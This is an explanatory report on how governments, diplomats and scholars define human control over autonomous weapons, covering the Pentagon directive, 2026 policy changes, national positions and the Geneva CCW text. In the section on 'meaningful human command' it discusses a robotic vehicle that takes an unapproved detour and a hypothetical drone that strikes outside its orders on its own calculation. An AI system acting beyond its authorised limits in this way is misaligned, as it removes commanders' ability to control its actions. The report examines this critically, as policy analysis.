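At the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits where and for how long the weapon can attack, and takes account of people and objects it should not hit. By the second review, the armed service must have demonstrated these things in tests. It also needs a completed legal review, a way to monitor the weapon in use, and the ability to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings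 requires a new review. Retraining an anti-tank munition to attack pickup trucks as well would presumably count as a substantial change.

Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous attack
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
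- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

The second and third exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", or military equipment, so they don't cover a gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base. They seem to cover one that fires at aircraft, even though an aircraft may have a crew.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the standard on human judgment and pass tests and a legal review, but they avoid scrutiny by officials outside the weapon's own programme. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though the waiver clause does not cover the standard on human judgment.

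Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviewers are. In 2019, seven years after the process began, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged the armed services from proposing autonomous weapons, their weapons may have fitted the exemptions, or the reviews may have been secret.

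Weapons under the directive must also comply with the Pentagon's wider rules for AI, on which there is a little more evidence. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

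Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the second senior review has to verify monitoring, among other things, so officials who don't know who will do the monitoring still have work to do before they can field an autonomous weapon.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the American counterpart of NATO's six phases. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg obtained the text. A new chapter predicts a move from the current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

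The same document tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The chapter describes a possible future and does not replace the directive's rules on developing and fielding weapons, but it shows that military planners expect people to move from approving attacks to supervising them.

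The Pentagon responded that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is a stronger promise than any in the directive. Read literally, it is hard to reconcile with the use of a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the critical decision is the decision to switch the gun on.

DiNapoli explains this ambiguity with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. A driver is in the loop if the loop includes turning the system on and steering, but only on the loop if the loop is the adjustment of speed. Officials have also used the phrase inconsistently. In 2021, a colonel in charge of requirements for defence against small drones said that the military had no authority to take people out of the loop. In 2024, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every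 autonomous decision.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. It did not specify what should happen to the standard on human judgment. It requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and correct it when necessary. A system could meet that definition if a supervisor could monitor it and switch it off, without having to approve any of its actions.

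Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy, though that policy may change.

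Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services. It is supposed to begin work by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer, whom the Pentagon wants to nominate by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. She writes that such a command needs authorisation from Congress. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create it under existing law, though he may need Congress for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress looks uncertain.

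None of the published milestones changes who may approve an attack. The command could still affect human control indirectly, because its planners want to test and field weapons faster and the senior review is one of the steps that take time.

The Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models it uses on classified networks, disagree about who should set limits on the models' use. In January, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took action against the company in February and March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons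 and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon holds that lawful use is the proper limit and that its commanders are already in charge of every decision. In line with the government's position, the June memorandum requires that no company be able to block or disable AI on which the armed forces depend.

### Which moments other governments count

Five other governments have described human control in policy papers or in statements to the talks in Geneva. Most of these texts are much shorter than the American directive. They were written for other governments and the public, so they may not match the orders that crews receive.

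| Government | Human input before activation | Human input after activation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Setting the weapon's operating limits | Live supervision, if the context calls for it |
| China | Less clearly specified | Ability to suspend the weapon at any time |
| Russia | Limits on targets, area and duration, and reliable design | Ability to intervene or switch the weapon off |
| Israel | Development, testing, legal review and planning | Depends on the weapon and the situation |
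| Netherlands | Choosing targets and weapons, and planning the attack | Assessment of the results, but not necessarily a chance to abort |

In a 2022 policy paper, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either live supervision or limits set beforehand can provide it. British governments have also said that they do not have fully autonomous weapons and do not intend to develop them. How much this excludes depends on the definition of "autonomous". A British doctrine publication of 2017 reserved the word for systems that can understand a commander's broader intent. The Harpy, a munition that finds and attacks radars unaided, can't do that, so it would not be autonomous under that definition.

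China's definition is also narrow. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, work without human control for their whole task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, its designers could avoid the label by adding an off switch, even if nobody would have time to use it.

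Russia accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to choose how. Its papers for the talks list methods similar to those of Boulanin and colleagues, including limits on time and area and the option of switching a weapon off. The papers also define lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance", which seems to exclude mines and homing missiles, and perhaps loitering munitions.

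Israel's approach is closest to the American one. Its diplomats have preferred the term "appropriate human judgment", which they say applies throughout a weapon's life, from development and testing to the decision to use it. They have not accepted a general rule that an operator must be able to veto each strike.

In 2015, advisers to the Dutch government defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching criteria people set beforehand, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it begins. They believed people could still control such a weapon meaningfully by choosing the targets, the weapon and the circumstances of its use. They called this the "wider loop", and the government adopted the idea. Ekelhof's account of targeting, which the government later commissioned, describes the same kind of control in more detail. Critics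 object that careful planning cannot replace judgment at the time of the attack.

Under the Dutch view, planners could have enough control over an anti-radar munition that nobody can recall if they knew the search area and chose a narrow target profile. The American directive would require senior officials to review the munition, and they could approve it on similar grounds. It would not meet China's condition for an acceptable weapon because nobody can suspend it, but it probably would not meet China's description of an unacceptable weapon either, because it does not learn.

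## Does existing practice amount to meaningful human control?

Governments' rules rarely specify how much human control over an attack is enough. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have tried to define a sufficient level, which they call "meaningful human control", but they disagree about whether weapons already in service meet that standard. If a guided bomb or a Phalanx gun does, a drone that works in a similar way may need little additional human control. But if current practice falls short, it is a poor guide to how much control new weapons need.

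### Origin and definitions

The group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 with a paper on British policy, and several more papers followed. It wanted international law to require such control "over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit the group with making the idea central, though they found the phrase in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02. They think it caught on partly because people without technical knowledge can understand it, and partly because it is vague enough for states to agree that people should control autonomous weapons without agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

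In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) told diplomats in Geneva that the word "meaningful" was intentionally vague and mainly marked a gap that governments still had to fill. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. The paper began with two premises: hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to does not really control the weapon. Governments would have to negotiate what lies between these two cases.

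Roff and Moyes then proposed four elements of control, which appear in the table below. A year earlier, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already use, reasoning that a definition most of those weapons failed would not help identify what is new about autonomous ones. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what connects people to a machine's behaviour closely enough to make them responsible for it. Their answer covers self-driving cars as well as weapons.

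| | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people control | Each attack | The use of a weapon | A system of people and machines |
| What the weapon needs | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Design and testing that allow effective control | Behaviour that responds to the relevant human reasons ("tracking") |
| What people need | Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the setting | Training, an informed and conscious decision, and enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful | At least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it ("tracing") |
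| Ability to intervene after activation | Needed, though another machine might do it | Not a separate condition | Not a separate condition |
| Accountability | A separate element | Follows from the informed decision | Follows from tracing |

The two standards differ mainly on what happens after launch. A commander who knows the target, the weapon and the surroundings could meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard with a missile that nobody can recall. Roff and Moyes also want some way to intervene in time, but they allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and a person cannot intervene within picoseconds.

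### Tracking and tracing

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an enemy tank parked beside a farm, and wants it to hold off if farm workers come close. The tracking condition requires the people and the machine together to change what they do when a morally important fact changes. If a worker walks up to the tank and the drone strikes anyway, because its software detects only the tank's shape, the system fails the condition. It would pass if the software could recognise the worker and break off the attack, or if an operator saw the worker and diverted the drone in time. A system can therefore meet the condition without live supervision, and adding a supervisor who isn't watching the screen does not help it do so.

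Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result. Suppose a drone's programmer knows that its software mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk, but not that the army will use it near farms, while the commander knows about the farms but not the fault. If the drone destroys a tractor, each can truthfully say they did not foresee it. Even if dozens of people made decisions before the strike, the system fails the condition because none of them knew enough to be held responsible for it.

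One of the two conditions can be met without the other. A commander who knowingly sends a crude weapon into a village is clearly responsible, even though the weapon cannot respond to anything the commander ought to care about.

### Control through planning and command

Some researchers and lawyers think armed forces already control weapons in the way that matters, through planning and command. In the cloudy-night mission described earlier, an F-16 pilot released a guided bomb at a compound the pilot never saw, but staff had chosen and checked the target. Ekelhof concludes in her ICRC post that people should ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical decisions, instead of whether the pilot controls the bomb. When a target turns up at short notice, staff may not even tell the pilot what kind of target it is. A good deal of ordinary bombing would fail a test based only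 on the pilot's knowledge. Ekelhof also warns that new rules based on a mistaken picture of targeting could weaken existing law.

Ekelhof describes how people share control but does not conclude from this that a weapon may select its own targets. Roorda accepts such a weapon if the commander is convinced before releasing it that its effects will be lawful.

CNA gives evidence that a person at the trigger is a weak safeguard. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties (17%). At Nasiriyah, A-10 pilots who had heard that no friendly troops were north of a bridge attacked a company of Marines there and killed at least ten. In Afghanistan, by contrast, civilian casualties fell after commanders began making some decisions at an earlier stage. CNA therefore wants states to treat human control as something people exercise across the whole targeting process.

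Roff and Moyes object that this places control too far from the strike. The law of armed conflict addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, from which Roff and Moyes infer that people must judge each attack individually, at the tactical level. A general who orders forces to clear a province of tanks does not control each strike there. If lawyers interpreted "attack" to cover the whole operation, one decision could authorise hundreds of strikes on objects that nobody had examined. Roff and Moyes would therefore forbid a weapon to begin another attack without a new order from a person.

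They concede that nobody has defined how large an attack can be. Striking two trucks in the same yard is presumably one attack, and striking two trucks 40 km apart probably is not, but the law sets no distance beyond which strikes count as separate attacks. A crew could not follow their rule without such a limit.

The fall in casualties in Afghanistan suggests that planning helps the person at the trigger, but it cannot show that planning could replace that person. Soldiers and aircrews there still made the final decisions, and better planning meant that they made fewer of them in a hurry. CNA itself concludes that human judgement remains essential for autonomous weapons. The planners of the F-16 mission had also chosen a particular building, whereas those who send a drone to search an area choose only a kind of object.

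### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, sees the same practice as the source of the problem. She distinguishes legal norms, which states write down, from social norms, which are shared but usually unstated ideas of appropriate behaviour. In her account, states have been forming a social norm about human control since the 1960s by building and using weapons.

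The practice began with air defence, where automation left operators with the passive but hurried role that Bode and Watts had described. The technology spread, and 89 states now operate air defence systems, according to a SIPRI count that Bode cites. Because a person remained in or on the loop, governments could describe the weapons as under human control. Having a few seconds to veto the system's action thus came to seem a normal amount of control, though no government had openly decided that it was enough.

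Bode finds the same pattern in newer equipment. The anti-personnel loitering munitions she and Watts studied can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, so the scene may change between launch and the moment an operator has to approve a strike. Decision support systems extend the process to earlier stages of targeting, where people and software share the work of interpreting information. Bode developed the theory behind this with the political scientist Hendrik Huelss. In 2018 they argued that the use of such weapons could set standards before diplomats agreed on any. If diplomats then based their definition of adequate control on current practice, they would be judging new weapons by habits people formed while using older ones.

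However, militaries do not always approve of their own practices. A navy may use automatic fire because nothing else stops a fast missile, and still regard it as an exception. The Pentagon's directive treats supervised ship defences as such an exception. Militaries have also sometimes increased human control, as happened with the Patriot missile system after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

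It is also unclear what level of control Bode thinks practice has declined from. British bomber crews released every bomb by hand in 1941, but the Butt Report, an official review that year, found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Planners today have far more control over what a bomb hits, even if the person who releases it has less to decide. Bode's claim of a decline is convincing for air defence operators, but less so for the use of force as a whole.

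Her main recommendation, which does not depend on this history, is that governments decide openly what the person is there to do. She lists five purposes that others have proposed: to keep someone accountable, correct the system's mistakes, stop it in an emergency, slow decisions down, or protect human dignity. These purposes can conflict. An officer whose job is to slow decisions down cannot also help a ship shoot at a missile 14 seconds away. If a rule merely requires a human in the loop, the officer has to guess which job matters more.

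### A standard for each weapon and use

If practice is an unreliable guide, the standard could come from law and ethics instead. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) derives three roles for people from the three main objections to autonomous weapons.

The first role is to act as a fail-safe. Researchers have fooled image recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still make some that no soldier would, and a person might catch those. The second role is to keep people accountable. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if it finds the necessary intent or knowledge, and everyone involved with an autonomous weapon might plausibly deny having had it. The third role is to preserve dignity, which requires that a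 human being decide whether another person dies, even an enemy soldier.

How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default have a person choose the target, either unaided or from several that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. For a preplanned target, a person might only need to confirm that nothing important has changed and approve the target that software has selected. A supervisor with a veto might be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied site or vehicle, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms would need more control because they are harder to predict. No exception would cover a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

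*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), by the lawyer Jonathan Kwik, also starts from legal duties. It divides control into awareness, the choice of weapon and its settings, control over the weapon's surroundings, prediction of its effects, and accountability.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use another idea, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, to explain why planning may not be enough. Himmelreich holds that a commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. He calls this "robust tracking control", which is different from the tracking condition above. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the commander must have good reason to think the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. That may be true for an hour over open sea, but in a city where people, vehicles and enemy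 machines keep moving, the commander's information soon goes out of date.

Existing practice still influences their scheme. They reject stricter definitions partly because these might ban weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. Bode would call that a habit to avoid. They have a separate reason to treat Iron Dome leniently, since it shoots at rockets and not at people, but the lack of protest doesn't strengthen that reason.

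Their exception for preplanned targets would also, oddly, hold an autonomous weapon to a stricter standard than an ordinary guided bomb sent against the same compound. Someone would have to confirm just before the attack that nothing important had changed, which the F-16 pilot above the clouds could not do. Supporters could reply that the standard for the bomb is too low, but then they would be criticising a common way of fighting as well as a new technology.

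The argument from dignity divides people most. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which kills its prey without disrespecting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the person is a legitimate target. Yet soldiers already fire artillery at enemies they never see as individuals. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why, if a person has decided that soldiers in a place may be killed, it is worse for a machine to choose which one.

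### Command or reliability instead of control

Others think control is the wrong requirement. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They object that such oversight depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that armed forces want from autonomous systems.

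Armies faced a similar problem with human subordinates who were out of contact, and developed mission command, which began in the Prussian army, to deal with it. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat capable machines in much the same way. A machine could divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, while the commander stayed responsible for the whole. S. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a more limited proposal, that commanders authorise specific actions in advance, as patients do when they write instructions for future medical care.

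Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented story about a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to ask about any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the purpose of the mission.

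The same behaviour is much less reassuring in an attack, where a drone that lost contact could strike something outside its orders because its software calculated that the commander would have agreed. A human subordinate who did this could face a court martial, and would also have had a duty to refuse an unlawful order. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command relies does not extend to machines. They think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough, but their only worked example involves no use of force.

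This disagreement is partly about words. Horowitz and Scharre do not require constant supervision, and Boulanin and colleagues call limits on area, time and risk control measures. If a commander sets tight limits that the machine cannot exceed, "command" and "control" may describe the same arrangement. Command and control differ when the machine may decide that the limits no longer apply.

Another proposal is to judge weapons by their results. Davidovic would drop human approval wherever a weapon works as well without it, but suggests that armed forces should perhaps not use AI at all for some purposes, such as hunting people by face recognition. CNA likewise asks diplomats to concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks. It compares weapons with early self-driving cars, which in one study crashed five times as often as ordinary cars without ever being at fault. They obeyed the rules of the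 road but did not anticipate bad drivers. A weapon could similarly comply with every legal rule and still kill people whom a better design would have spared. CNA adds that if autonomous weapons prove to make fewer mistakes, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires.

Proving that would take a lot of evidence. If a weapon hits the wrong target with probability p in each attack, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough attacks without a mistake to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives roughly

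n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 test attacks without a mistake. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. If the weapon made one mistake, they would need about 475 attacks to show the 1% rate. The tests also have to resemble the next war, in which an enemy will try to deceive the sensors. Even a low error rate does not determine who is responsible for the remaining errors.

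### Three weapons and the verdicts on them

The table applies each view to a preplanned guided bomb, a Patriot battery in automatic mode and a drone that searches an area on its own. None of these writers has judged all three, so most of the verdicts extend their reasoning to cases they did not discuss. Command and reliability have separate rows because they can lead to different answers.

| View | Guided bomb | Patriot in automatic mode | Drone searching alone |
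|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and command provide control | Controlled, because staff chose and checked the target | Controlled if whoever set the mode understood what it would fire at | Controlled if planners know the area and keep the search small and short |
| Practice has lowered the standard | People chose the target, though software may have influenced them | Too little control, even with a crew at the console | Too little control, because nobody knows what the drone will hit |
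| The standard varies with weapon and use | Controlled, because people chose the target | Acceptable only as an agreed exception with a working veto | Not controlled |
| Command should replace control | Acceptable, because the bomb carries out a specific order | Acceptable within tested limits | Acceptable if the drone stays within the commander's intent |
| Reliability should replace control | Depends on how often such bombs hit the wrong people | Depends on whether crews prevent more errors than they cause | Acceptable if it errs less often than people do |

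Nearly everyone would allow the guided bomb, but they disagree about where the control lies. Ekelhof finds it in the whole organisation, while someone who looks only at the cockpit finds very little. They could avoid the word "control" and ask who chose the compound, what those people knew about it, and who could still have stopped the attack. Intelligence staff and a commander chose the compound, they knew what was in a checked file, and the pilot could have stopped the attack until release. Two people could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether to call it meaningful control, because they define the term differently.

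The verdicts on Patriot depend much more on facts. In CNA's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, a radar aircraft had tracked the jet and reported it as friendly. The Patriot operator had not been watching the available information and did not examine the track before ordering the launchers to be ready. CNA treats this as a failure of human judgement, whereas Bode would say that the job had made such a failure likely. An army could test both explanations by giving some crews much better training, feeding false tracks to all the crews, and comparing how many each group caught. If the better-trained crews still missed most of the false tracks, Bode's explanation would look stronger.

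Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons only partly fits Patriot. It suits a battery that protects a base against ballistic missiles, but Patriot also shoots at crewed aircraft. Both mention Patriot only to warn about automation bias.

They disagree most about the searching drone, and more evidence would not fully settle the disagreement, because part of it is about values. If trials proved that such a drone hit the wrong target half as often as human crews do, Davidovic would have little reason left to object. CNA and Roorda would probably accept the drone in suitable places, and so would Hepworth and colleagues if it operated within its orders. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject it, because no person would have chosen the individual it killed. If the trials instead showed twice as many mistakes, almost everyone would reject the drone, and the argument about dignity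 would hardly matter in practice. Nobody has published such trials, so each side can assume the error rate that suits its case.

### When an accepted weapon sets a precedent

People who defend a new weapon often cite older ones as precedent. Navies have used Phalanx for more than 40 years, and Israel developed the Harpy more than 30 years ago. Both weapons can select targets by themselves, and no treaty bans either. By this reasoning, a new drone that selects its own targets would seem to need no special justification.

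The argument works if the reasons for accepting the old weapon apply equally to the new one. If a navy replaces Phalanx with a more accurate gun that has the same target profile, range and veto, people who accepted the old gun have no obvious reason to reject the new one. But the fact that a weapon selects its own targets does not explain why anybody accepted it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the American definition covers both Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the Harpy NG, which can search for up to nine hours, long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school. Phalanx differs even more from a drone that hunts military trucks.

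| Reason to accept Phalanx against missiles | Does it apply to a drone that hunts trucks? |
|---|---|
| Nobody is aboard the target | No, trucks have drivers |
| Few harmless objects resemble the target | No, many civilian trucks look similar |
| The gun reaches only about 1.5 km | No, the drone may search many square kilometres |
| The crew can watch and stop the gun | Only while the drone's link works |
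| People are too slow to aim and fire themselves | Usually not, though jamming may prevent them from steering |

The first two reasons are weaker than they look, even for Phalanx. Its computer measures speed and course but cannot tell whether anyone is aboard a target. The reasons apply fully only when the crew keep aircraft and friendly ships out of the way, as the rounds that hit the Missouri showed.

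The argument also fails if states never accepted the old weapon. Other governments may have stayed silent because they did not know how it worked or which mode its crew used. Governments do not consent to both modes merely by failing to object to a brochure that advertises "autonomous and manual modes". For a practice to become customary international law, states must follow it because they believe the law permits or requires it, and it is hard to show that states hold such a belief about a setting that armed forces keep secret.

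Even openly accepting a practice can turn out to be a mistake. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them, and long use revealed the harm. The US Army similarly trusted Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 because of a lack of accidents. A long record without a known disaster is useful evidence only if somebody was looking for smaller failures.

Precedents can also build on one another until the latest weapon has little in common with the first. Take the illustrative munition from the earlier calculation, which searched 10 square kilometres and had about a 10% chance of at least one false match. Suppose each new model searches an area half as large again as the last, and officials approve it because it differs so little from its predecessor. After six models the area is

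10 × 1.5^6 ≈ 114 square kilometres,

and the chance of a false match, with the same sensor and the same density of civilian vehicles, is about 68%. Officials who compared each model only with the previous one would never have faced a large change. They would have noticed it if they had compared the sixth model with the first, and asked whether the original reasons for approval still applied.

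## Where do the Geneva talks draw the line?

Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than ten years about which features matter when comparing a new weapon with an older one. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which meant writing the content of possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. The member states agreed on the result on the night of 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference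 on Disarmament (2026) confirmed.

### Which weapons the text covers

Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* reproduces an early draft. The draft covered weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage a target without further intervention" by an operator. Another clause added weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and a third excluded remotely controlled munitions and mines. Article 36 welcomed the clause on nominal input because it would stop governments from exploiting a loophole. It also pointed out that mines meet the basic definition, though other treaties already deal with them.

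The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer has either additional clause. It covers combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under a new clause, a weapon still counts even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

The chair added this clause because some delegations feared that the word "identify", which he had restored after an earlier revision dropped it, would narrow the definition (Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). A government might have argued, for instance, that the staff who load a radar signature into a Harpy have already identified its target. A few observers doubted that the clause would prevent such arguments.

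Delegates revised the clause again in the last week. A few hours before the adoption, the chair stated his understanding of it for the record, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. On his reading, the test is what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. The definition covers a weapon that picks its targets from a class when planners or operators have named only that class, but apparently not one for which they themselves determine a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation.

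An officer who sends a missile against six tanks that a drone has just filmed on a road has chosen a specific group of targets, while one who sends it to hit any tank in an area of 10 square kilometres has chosen a class of target. An order to destroy "the tank company in that forest" is harder to classify, because the officer knows the formation but may not know which vehicles in the forest belong to it.

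| Clause | July 2024 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Can select and engage without further intervention | Can identify, select and engage without an operator's intervention | Is capable of doing so |
| Parameters set beforehand | No clause | Weapon still counts | Weapon still counts, unless people determined a specific target or group |
| Nominal human input | Weapon counts as autonomous | No clause | Apparently no clause |
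| Remotely controlled munitions | Excluded | No clause, but they fail the basic test | Apparently the same |
| Mines | Excluded | No clause | Apparently no clause |

Removing the clause on nominal input matters most when people approve targets that software proposes. A weapon that cannot fire until somebody presses a button does not attack without human intervention, even if that person presses it within two seconds every time. The December draft would have states reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that meet its definition. This safeguard would not cover a system that falls outside the definition because a person approves each target, even though the experiments described earlier found that people often defer to a machine's advice.

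The capability test may close part of the gap, because a drone that could attack with its approval prompt turned off would count as autonomous even if its owner always left the prompt on. But the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that the experts paid little attention to what "selecting" a target means, though selection distinguishes these weapons from decision-support tools. When software offers one name and an officer accepts it, either could be said to have selected the target.

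### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. In the last week of talks, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, so "human" would describe only the judgment.

Israel supported the change. Its delegate said people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over a weapon's operation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the new order, arguing that human control is only one of the controls that lawful use may require.

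Others thought the change could weaken the text. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the paragraph still made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh was more concerned that humans could exercise it "directly or indirectly", which might make their involvement only remote or procedural.

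Bangladesh had identified the more important concession, which is that human control can be indirect. Italy's delegate confirmed after the adoption that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. If indirect control is enough, a commander who sets a search area and then loses contact with the weapon may still be in control of it, much as the Dutch government's "wider loop" would allow.

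Delegates also discussed wording under which people would remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. The objection is convincing for defence against a fast missile but much less so for a drone that spends an hour searching for trucks.

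Even the ICRC did not ask for constant control. Its delegate said humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC regards this requirement as a consequence of existing law, not a new standard.

Just before the adoption, Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, similarly stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. No other delegation spoke at that short meeting, though Israel and Singapore had argued against constant control earlier in the week.

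Türkiye and the ICRC agree that the text adds no new standard but draw opposite conclusions. The ICRC considers the practical measures in the text a minimum that every user must meet, while Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Canada said the practical measures were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to follow in full.

### The practical measures

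The December draft lists five ways to secure human judgment and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- safeguards so that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself
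- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

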